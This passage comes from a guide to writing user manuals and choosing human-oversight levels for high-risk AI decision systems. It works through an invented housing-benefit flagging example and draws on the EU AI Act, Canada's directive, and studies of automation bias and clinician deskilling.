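The result also depends on whether a study counts patients or alerts. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction separately, which is closer to what a doctor experiences, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window,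 perhaps because their hospitals had adjusted the model.

### Finding the failure conditions

A provider can find many failure conditions before the first customer does. Five searches cover most of the ground:

1. **Weak inputs.** Read the false flags and missed errors from the test and look for something they share, such as an unusual kind of tenancy.
2. **Missing data.** Delete one field at a time from the test forms, run them again and see how the flags change.
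3. **Groups with worse results.** Calculate error rates for every group that has enough cases.
4. **Other software.** Follow each piece of data from the form to the model and each flag to its destination. Check units, blank fields and delays along the way.
5. **Predictable misuse.** Watch officers on a busy day and ask which shortcuts they would take.

Epic advises against relying on its second model's score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice and had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital with a slow laboratory would need to know this, and its staff would need another way to screen new arrivals.

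The surrounding software can also make a sound model perform worse. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it goes off, to spare staff repeated interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues nevertheless recommend muting, because it greatly reduced the number of alerts. Muting may therefore make a system easier for staff to work with but also cause it to miss the onset of sepsis. The manual should report how muting affects both detection and the number of alerts.

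Each entry in the manual needs four parts: the condition, how it shows, the likely harm and what the user should do. These entries are for the benefits case:

| Condition | How it shows | Likely harm | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tenants share a home and each claims part of the rent | The system flags both applications and cites the rent | Both tenants wait for a needless check | Add the two amounts and compare the total with the tenancy agreement |
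| The applicant leaves the optional "other income" box blank, and the system reads it as zero | The flag cites "other income: 0" | The officer suspects that the applicant is hiding income | Ask the applicant to complete the box, then run the form again |
| The applicant is self-employed | 82% of flags on this group are wrong, against 62% for others | Late payments to people who made no error | Check income over 12 months before contacting the applicant |
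| An update to the authority's case software sends monthly rent where the model expects weekly rent | The number of flags jumps overnight, and most cite the rent | Officers cannot keep up, and payments are late | Switch off the flags, call the provider and rerun the affected forms |
| Officers treat an unflagged application as already checked | Files on unflagged claims contain no record of the usual checks | Up to 800 errors a year go unnoticed | Carry out the usual checks whether or not there is a flag |

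Writers are most likely to leave out the second column. When the case software changes its units, an officer cannot see the change itself, only that Tuesday's list is three times as long as Monday's.

British councils have guidance of this kind for the risk scores that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends them on existing housing-benefit claims. DWP's *Appendix A* (2021) warns that claims from people in supported accommodation often score high because their benefits are large and more likely to end. The scores also don't account for any recent review by the council. If staff reviewed such a claim a month or two ago, the guidance advises them to move on to the claim with the next highest score. It explains when the problem occurs, how to recognise it and what to do, but it focuses more on wasted staff time than on how repeated reviews affect the tenant.

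### A checklist drawn from the AI Act

A provider working alone may look for failures only where it expects them. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader starting point by listing 40 sources of risk that Articles 9 to 15 of the Act address, mostly without calling them risk sources.

They first split the articles into 111 statements, then removed those that imposed no duty on providers or deployers, which left 87 requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted these by main purpose, weighting each vote by the rater's confidence. They classed 40 as duties to run a process, 20 as duties to document something and only 27 as directly about risks specific to AI. Any rater who saw such a risk in a requirement also wrote a short label for it. Two researchers independently merged the 107 labels and kept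 only those they could trace to the legal text, then settled their differences by discussion.

| Group | Number | Examples of risk sources | A question for the benefits case |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Data and its management | 17 | Wrong labels; unrepresentative, incomplete or biased data; leaks of sensitive information; poor traceability | Did past officers overlook certain errors, so that the training data records faulty applications as correct? |
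| People using the system | 13 | Output that people cannot interpret; misuse; automation bias; staff without the right skills; no means of stopping the system | Can an officer switch off the flags without calling the company? |
| Technical faults and security | 10 | Low accuracy; lack of robustness; bias that reinforces itself through feedback; manipulated training data or inputs | Does the yearly retraining use only the applications that officers checked because of a flag? |

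The list's question about retraining can help a provider find a problem it would probably miss by looking only at last year's wrong flags. If the model learns mainly from applications it has already flagged, it may become better at finding familiar errors and never learn about the others.

For each of the 40 items, the company can write a failure entry, cite the part of the manual that covers it, or record why it does not apply. Some items, such as stolen training data, may belong in the technical file because an officer can do nothing about them.

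One limitation of the list is that all four raters worked for the same institution. They also agreed least about which requirements concerned AI-specific risks. The analysis covers the Act as of May 2026, before the July amendments. Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum, because Article 9 requires providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks, including those that no other article mentions. For example, they note that the requirements do not explicitly address changes in the data after testing, so a provider has to add that item.

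### Failures that nobody foresaw

A checklist of failure conditions will miss any that nobody has imagined. The DWP's housing-benefit model, for example, performed much worse after launch than in its pilot. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that 64% of the claims flagged as high-risk in the pilot were paying the wrong amount, compared with 37%, 34% and 37% in the three years after launch. More than 200,000 people had correct claims reviewed. The tool used fixed statistical formulas rather than machine learning, so choosing a simpler technique does not prevent this kind of failure.

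Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, calls the reviews intrusive and the wasted checks pointless in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). DWP could reply that the reviews saved £2.71 for every pound spent in 2021–22. The programme continued, and in *LA Welfare Direct 12/2025* (2025) DWP was preparing councils for its seventh year. But a council that planned its work around the pilot would have expected about one in three reviews to be wasted, when the actual figure was almost two in three.

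A list of failure conditions might not have predicted that fall. The manual could still have warned that the 64% came from a pilot and that nobody had measured the model in routine use. A provider cannot know every way in which its system will fail, but it does know what it tested. It can therefore compare the scope statement with the test population line by line and write down every difference. For the benefits system, the result might be:

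- We have not tested applications made under the 2026–27 benefit rates.
- Our test included only 12 applicants in temporary accommodation, too few to estimate an error rate.
- We have not measured whether officers make better decisions with the flags than without them.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also state the gaps in their sepsis study. They could not judge how the second version of the model performs without local adjustment, they did not measure its effect on deaths, and their definition left out patients with sepsis whom doctors never treated. A hospital planning to install the model unadjusted would know that the results did not apply to its use of the model.

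A provider could always add more untested conditions to its list, and might use a long list to shift blame to its customers. It is better to list only the untested conditions that a reasonable buyer would assume had been tested, and to explain what the buyer should do about each. A warning isn't enough for a gap within the stated scope, so the company should either test the system on applicants in temporary accommodation or exclude them from the scope until it has.

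## Choosing the level of human oversight

A manual that lists the ways a system can fail also has to state who could catch each failure, and when. *Human oversight* means the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop a system while it is in use. The term alone is too vague for a manual, because it could mean an officer who decides every claim or a manager who reads a few files each quarter.

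### Four levels of oversight

The idea of grading human control comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in their work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At middle levels, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves or, at a higher level, unless the person objects within a set time. At the highest level, the computer acts without human input. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that parts of the same job can be automated to different degrees. The benefits system, for example, analyses applications automatically, but an officer decides what action to take.

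Most offices do not need ten levels. Four are usually enough for a manual:

| Level | What the person sees | Time available | What the person can undo | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides with the system's advice | The whole case and the advice | As long as the decision normally takes | Nothing has happened yet, so there is nothing to undo | The person starts adopting the advice as the decision |
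| A person approves each output | A proposed result, perhaps with reasons | Often only seconds or minutes | Any output, before it takes effect | The queue grows and approval becomes a click |
| A person supervises and can intervene | A live display or alerts, not every case | The time between the alert and the effect | Future actions, and past ones if they are reversible | The alert comes too late or not at all |
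| People audit samples afterwards | Finished cases and their records | Days or weeks | Only effects that are still reversible | The harm has already happened, and rare errors escape the sample |

Many documents use the phrase "human in the loop", which a column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) defines as a human decision before an output becomes final. This covers both advice and approval. "Human on the loop" means supervision. The column warns that people often use "human in the loop" loosely and sometimes inaccurately, so a manual should describe the person's task.

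People who make decisions with a system's advice can gradually come to follow it by default. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS recommends that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on such advice treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

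Organisations may not notice when human involvement has become a formality. *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports that most employers the ICO examined thought their automated recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence showed that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

A supervisor needs a sign that something is wrong and enough time to act on it. The EDPS warns that software may not hand over a case it can't handle unless its designers built in a way to do so. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with too little training and information about it struggled to override it. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

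An audit comes too late to prevent harm to the person whose case is audited. But auditors can see patterns that don't show up in any single case, such as the extra false flags on self-employed applicants. Audits are therefore worth adding to the other levels.

More human involvement is not always safer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they assume that pairing a person with a machine will combine their strengths. They may instead get a slow process in which the person still can't take an unusual case into account.

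### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't substitute human oversight for an accurate system.

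The article requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but doesn't list levels. For the benefits system, the risk is that someone loses rent money. The system's autonomy is low if a flag only prompts a check and much higher if the flag also stops a payment. The context includes the size of the officers' backlog.

The provider must identify the oversight measures before it supplies the system. It can build them into the product where technically feasible, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a button for dismissing a flag and specify that the deployer must have an officer open every flagged application.

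Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for the people overseeing the system, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | What a benefits officer would need |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates, known failure conditions and a daily count of flags |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder on the screen that seven in ten flags are wrong |
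| Interpret the output correctly | The reasons for each flag and an explanation of what a flag means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to dismiss a flag without a manager's approval |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A switch that turns off the flags and sends every claim through the ordinary checks |

These abilities do not guarantee good working conditions. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise the Act for not specifying how to organise oversight or how long it should last. An officer could have all five abilities on screen but only three minutes for each application. Article 14 sets no minimum time, so the manual should set one.

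The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which usually means recognising people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police looking for a dangerous suspect may not have time to find a second qualified checker. But the wrongful arrests in the United States show how much a false match can harm someone in police work. The requirement also doesn't make the two people use different evidence. If both compare the same blurry photograph with the same mug shot, they can easily make the same mistake. A manual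 for such a system could require one of them to check something other than the face, such as where the person was at the time of the crime.

A provider can't avoid the duties that come with high-risk status by placing a person between the system and the decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, which state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human oversight is itself one of those duties.

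The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The software company therefore could not avoid classification by selling the flags and a payment recommendation as separate products.

### The Canadian rule by impact level

Appendix C of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the level of human involvement on a system's impact level, as determined by the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The table paraphrases the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text and the Government of Canada's draft of November 2024.

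| Impact level | 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | The system may decide without direct human involvement | The system may decide and assess without direct human involvement, but people take part in quality assurance and can override its decisions |
| III and IV | The process must have specific points where people intervene, and a human must make the final decision | The process must have clearly defined human involvement. People review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override them. A human must make the final decision |

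Both versions draw the line between levels II and III. Later guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirms that human involvement still increases with the impact level. Departments should use the published Directive for the current wording.

Under the 2023 text, a department could rely on sample audits at levels I and II. The draft adds a power to override, which is closer to supervision. At levels III and IV, a person must at least approve each decision. The same rule applies to both levels, even though the draft describes the effects of level III decisions as difficult to reverse and those of level IV as irreversible.

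### Fixed levels or an open standard

The Canadian rule is easy to check because an inspector needs to know only the system's level and who makes the final decision. A short-staffed department cannot argue that its level III system is reliable enough to decide alone.

Two systems with the same score may need different oversight if one advises on a single case a week and the other processes thousands overnight. The score also depends heavily on the data a system uses, and that data does not show whether a reviewer has enough time or information. An officer who accepts 200 recommendations in an hour has technically made 200 final decisions, but the draft's requirement to review for accuracy and appropriateness makes this harder to defend.

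The EU standard can account for these differences, but the provider initially decides what is "commensurate". Two careful companies could choose different levels of oversight for the same product, and a careless one could choose the cheapest level it thinks it can justify.

EU data protection law partly fills this gap. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends judging a person's part in a decision by aspects such as authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. For example, an officer who accepts every recommendation without reading it would fail on diligence.

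An open standard may suit a law that covers many kinds of system, but in a manual it would leave each office to guess how much oversight is needed. Whoever writes a manual knows the system and its setting, so they can use the EU's factors to set a fixed instruction.

### A procedure for choosing

The author should choose a level for each effect of the system, because the same flag can lead to a phone call or a refusal. Five questions help:

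1. **Severity.** What happens to the person if the output is wrong and nobody notices? If they could lose their home, income, health or liberty, a person should make the decision or at least approve each output. For a minor inconvenience, supervision or an audit may be enough.
2. **Reversibility.** What can the organisation restore, and how soon? If it can't fully undo a serious effect, someone has to check the output before the effect occurs.
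3. **Speed.** How long is it from the output to the effect, and how long does a proper review take? If the review takes longer, the organisation has to delay the effect or build automatic limits into the system.
4. **Volume.** How many outputs need a review, and how many hours would that take? Compare the answer with the hours staff actually have.
5. **Independent information.** What does the reviewer know that the system doesn't? Someone who sees only the system's inputs and score can do little more than judge whether the score looks plausible.

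The severity and reversibility of the possible harm set the minimum level of oversight. Whether that level would work in practice depends on the speed and volume of decisions and the information reviewers have. If it wouldn't work, the organisation should change the process or give up that use of the system rather than choose a lower level, because a wrong refusal does the same harm however busy the staff are.

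The procedure does not always require a person to check every case. A bank has to decide within moments whether to block a suspicious card payment, so nobody can approve each block. Supervision is a sensible choice if the customer can get the card working again with a short phone call, but not if it takes three days.

The purpose of oversight also affects what the reviewer needs. Corrêa and colleagues identify three fairness-related reasons for oversight: to reduce errors and bias, to make a person answerable, and to bring empathy and context into the decision. An auditor can find errors in last month's files, but only someone who can speak to the applicant before the decision can learn that a form is incomplete because the applicant was in hospital.

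### The benefits case

The flagging system has three effects that need separate treatment.

| Effect | Harm if the system is wrong | Can the authority undo it? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer checks a flagged claim | The applicant waits for a needless check | It can pay the money later but can't undo a missed rent payment | A person decides with advice, within a time limit |
| The authority refuses or reduces a claim | The applicant falls behind on rent and may lose the home | It can pay arrears but may not be able to restore the tenancy | A person decides, using evidence other than the flag |
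| An unflagged claim receives only the ordinary checks | The authority pays too much or too little | Usually, though repaying money can cause hardship | A person decides as usual, and people audit a sample |

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how serious such errors can become. HIIG's *AI under supervision* recounts that the tax authorities used an AI system with human oversight to identify possible fraud. Despite this oversight, they wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay significant amounts, and many got into financial difficulties.

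The speed of checks matters even though a flag triggers nothing automatically, because the authority doesn't pay a claim while it waits for a check. The manual therefore needs a time limit for checks and a rule for what happens when it runs out. If the claim stayed in the queue after that, the flag would in effect block payment.

Suppose a proper check takes 45 minutes and an officer can spend six hours a day on checks, or 1,500 hours a year. Checking the 4,000 flags would take 3,000 hours and require two full-time officers. The lower threshold produces 7,500 flags, which would require almost four. If the authority had only one officer to check the 4,000 flags, or 16 a day, each application would get about 22 minutes. It should then hire another officer or raise the threshold. Raising the threshold would mean fewer flags but more missed errors.

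The officer has independent information only if the authority provides it. The system reads only the online form, but an officer can also check the tenancy agreement and proof of income and phone the applicant. If the officer's screen shows only the form and the flag, the check fails the last test even if it takes 45 minutes.

The authority could audit ten unflagged claims a week, or 520 a year. Since 800 of the 36,000 unflagged claims contain a material error, the sample should include about 12 of them. The audit would probably detect a tripling of missed errors but not a rise of a fifth.

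### When the Canadian level falls from III to II

Suppose again that a Canadian federal department uses the system, and that the deduction for its safeguards moves it from level III to level II. The rules on human involvement then loosen.

| Subject | Level III | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A person must make it | The system may make it |
| People's role (2024 draft) | Review decisions or recommendations, with power to override | Quality assurance, with power to override |
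| Training (2024 draft) | Recurring, and covers technical aspects of the system | High-level training for each role |
| Approval to operate | Deputy head | None in the 2023 text; assistant deputy minister in the 2024 draft |

The answers to the five questions stay the same. A refusal does as much harm as before, and the department still can't restore a lost tenancy, so an officer should still decide every flagged claim. But the human-involvement rule would no longer stop the department from automatically refusing all flagged claims, even though seven in ten contain no material error. Other legal duties, such as procedural fairness, might still prevent this. The main written rule keeping an officer in the decision would then be the one in the manual, so the department should require a senior official's approval before anyone removes that rule.

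The department could make better use of its new freedom by letting the system approve unflagged claims. The system would not refuse any applicants, and about 98% of unflagged claims contain no material error. But officers' ordinary checks catch some of the 800 errors that the system misses. Without those checks, the department would need a much larger audit, including a search for people it had underpaid.

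### A model oversight clause

The company and the authority could agree on this clause, which is invented like the rest of the case:

> A benefits officer who has completed the training course decides every flagged claim, and no officer checks more than eight a day. The officer completes the check within five working days of the flag, unless the applicant still has to send a document. If the officer misses the deadline for any other reason, the flag lapses and the officer decides the claim in the ordinary way. Nobody refuses, reduces or withholds a payment before the check is complete. The officer first reads the application, the tenancy agreement and the proof of income, and notes any error. The screen hides the reasons for the flag and any known failure condition that applies until the officer has done this. The officer may contact the applicant at any point and may dismiss a flag without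 a manager's approval. The officer may refuse or reduce a claim because of an error only after confirming the error with a document or with the applicant, and must name it in the decision. The team leader on duty may switch off the flags for the whole office, and all claims then go through the ordinary checks. The system records its version, the flag and the reasons for it. The officer records the first note, the evidence used, the decision and the reason for upholding or dismissing the flag. Each week, a second officer checks ten unflagged claims chosen at random and records any errors.

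Reading the documents first takes longer than going straight to the problem the system has found, but it lets the officer form an opinion before seeing the system's explanation. The authority should time a few dozen checks before it accepts the limit of eight a day.

The officer has to give a reason for upholding a flag as well as for dismissing it. If only dismissals needed a reason, agreeing with the system would be quicker than disagreeing. *Human review*, audit guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, similarly advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including any challenge to the system and what the reviewers considered.

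Officers also need to know that they can use their power safely. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. The authority could promise not to discipline an officer for dismissing a flag in good faith with a recorded reason. It should also give anyone it asks to review the system as a whole the power to make changes. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

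## Testing whether the people in charge of oversight catch errors

An oversight clause protects applicants only if the officer notices when the system is wrong. Officers can miss errors because they rely too much on the system's output (automation bias) or because they have become less able to do the task unaided after getting used to the system's help (*loss of skill*, or deskilling).

Automation bias takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an officer reduces a correct housing-benefit claim because the system flagged it. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when an officer skims an unflagged claim and misses a wrong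 rent figure.

### How experts respond to wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with the group sizes in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

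| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated images without a suggestion, so these gaps combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the system was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that suggestions can sway experts, but not how often this will happen in a hospital.

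Unlike the mammogram experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans both ways. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Experience seems to help, but the mammogram results suggest that a manual can't rely on it alone.

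Errors of omission may be harder to notice. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the unmarked cancers closely parallel the 800 benefit applications that contain an error and carry no flag.

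Explanations and training are common remedies, and neither has solved the problem in trials. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians. In another randomised trial, which Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI could consult a large language model. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received ordinary suggestions. Because all the doctors were trained, the trial doesn't show whether the course helped. A benefits manual that relies on a half-day course and a list of reasons beside each flag still needs some evidence that they work.

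### People who overrule good advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the study's method.

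First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They did a timed addition task and played a game in which they could return some, all or none of the money that a lender's stake had earned. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" model's inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" model left out.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. One group had no AI, a second saw grades from the fair model and a third saw grades from the generic model. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

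The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model, which discriminated in favour of men, as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women, despite the warning. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the bias over nationality.

Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was *algorithm aversion*, reluctance to accept a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and that people also overrode the fair model to favour the kind of candidate they preferred. But personal preferences influenced choices about as much with AI as without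 it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people's biases persist when they use a fair system than that the system worsens them.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates for interview, and their choices reflected the bias of simulated AI recommendations. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little else to base their choices on, which may partly explain why they followed the recommendations.

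Participants whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed afterwards wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that deals with both human and AI bias. In the benefits case, "dismiss the flag if the tenancy agreement confirms the rent on the form" would be better guidance than "use your judgement", because it gives the officer a test and lets someone else check the decision later.

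### Whether skill fades

UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* covers a study of four Polish centres that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in August 2025. The study was the only direct evidence of lost skill that Sánchez's search found. Doctors at the centres had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, but they still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

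The 19 experienced doctors carried out 795 examinations without AI before it was introduced and another 648 without it afterwards. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

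| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. This trial wasn't randomised either, and the inexperienced doctors took well over a year to complete it, so ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

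Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in the Polish study still used AI in some examinations and worked without it in others, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. A loss of skill might therefore fade once the AI is gone. Benefits officers would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they move between flagged and unflagged claims every day. The Norwegian result is more relevant to what happens after the authority switches the system off.

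Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. An authority can at least measure it by giving officers closed claims with known errors, recording how many errors they find unaided, and repeating the test each year with different claims of similar difficulty. The first test must take place before launch, because afterwards the authority can't find out how well officers did before they had the flags. Sánchez proposes evaluating audits of this kind for doctors, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent harm.

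### Where people and machines do better together

The best evidence in favour of human review with AI comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening by radiologists with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Sánchez, the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. They did not miss more cancers, since 1.55 per 1,000 women had a cancer come to light between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 under the standard method. In a randomised colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

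AI does not always help. When 50 doctors worked through written cases, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%. In *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their recommendations about whether to take a tissue sample were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards.

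Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can check its output easily. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much thought as reaching one. This is still a hypothesis, although *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It gives the software company a practical reason to prefer a flag that reads "rent on form: £900; usual rent for this address: £700" to one that reads "risk score: 82", because the officer can check the first against the tenancy agreement.

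### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that provide for human oversight of algorithms in government. It argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies make it acceptable for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems without fixing them. Suppliers and agencies can then blame the person overseeing the system when something goes wrong.

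In the benefits case, for example, suppose an officer has six minutes for each flagged claim and wrongly reduces one, and the tenant falls into arrears. The company can point out that its manual required the officer to check the documents, and the authority can point to its policy that an officer makes every decision. The officer would take the blame despite having the least control over the error rate and the workload.

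Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a high-stakes decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green does not want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone.

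The MASAI trial shows that people working with AI can do better than people without it, so the poor record of oversight isn't universal. But reading mammograms is a narrow task with an outcome that doctors can later verify, and Green is mainly concerned with courts, police and welfare agencies. One could also reply to Green that imperfect oversight is still worth having. If officers correct only half of the false flags on housing-benefit claims, they still protect 1,400 applicants a year. Green could answer that we should compare this with not using the system at all, because without it nobody would have flagged those applicants.

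Before an agency uses a system, it can't fully show that its officers catch the system's errors, but it can get most of the evidence by testing them on closed claims, where mistakes won't affect anyone's rent. Requiring public approval is more demanding and may be excessive for a small authority buying a minor tool. But requiring evidence before use is reasonable, and a manual can include that requirement even where the law does not.

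### Whether awareness of the bias is enough

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this as too weak. A provider could treat it as a duty to display a notice, such as a line on the officer's screen saying that most flags are wrong. An officer can read that line every day and still accept flags too readily.

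Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that deployers should share the duty to address automation bias. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. But automation bias also comes from workload, fatigue and the working environment, which only the deployer can change. They also argue that courts should read the article as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, because it requires oversight to be effective.

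They acknowledge reasons for the cautious wording. Research on the causes of the bias in high-risk uses and how to correct it is still uncertain. Strong measures could also overcorrect. If the company taught officers to distrust every flag, they would dismiss some of the 1,200 correct ones, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests this could happen. A stricter duty would also be hard to enforce, since a single wrong decision rarely proves that the officer was biased.

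They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research. They call testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. The draft European standard on human oversight has clauses on testing for automation bias, so the final version may go further than the Act. The uncertainty is a good reason not to write one remedy into law. It also makes testing more useful to an individual authority, which can find out whether its own officers trust the flags too much or too little.

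### What reviewing flags can and can't correct

The authority needs two full-time officers to check the 4,000 flags at 45 minutes each. Shorter checks would take fewer staff:

| Time per check | Hours a year | Full-time officers |
|---:|---:|---:|
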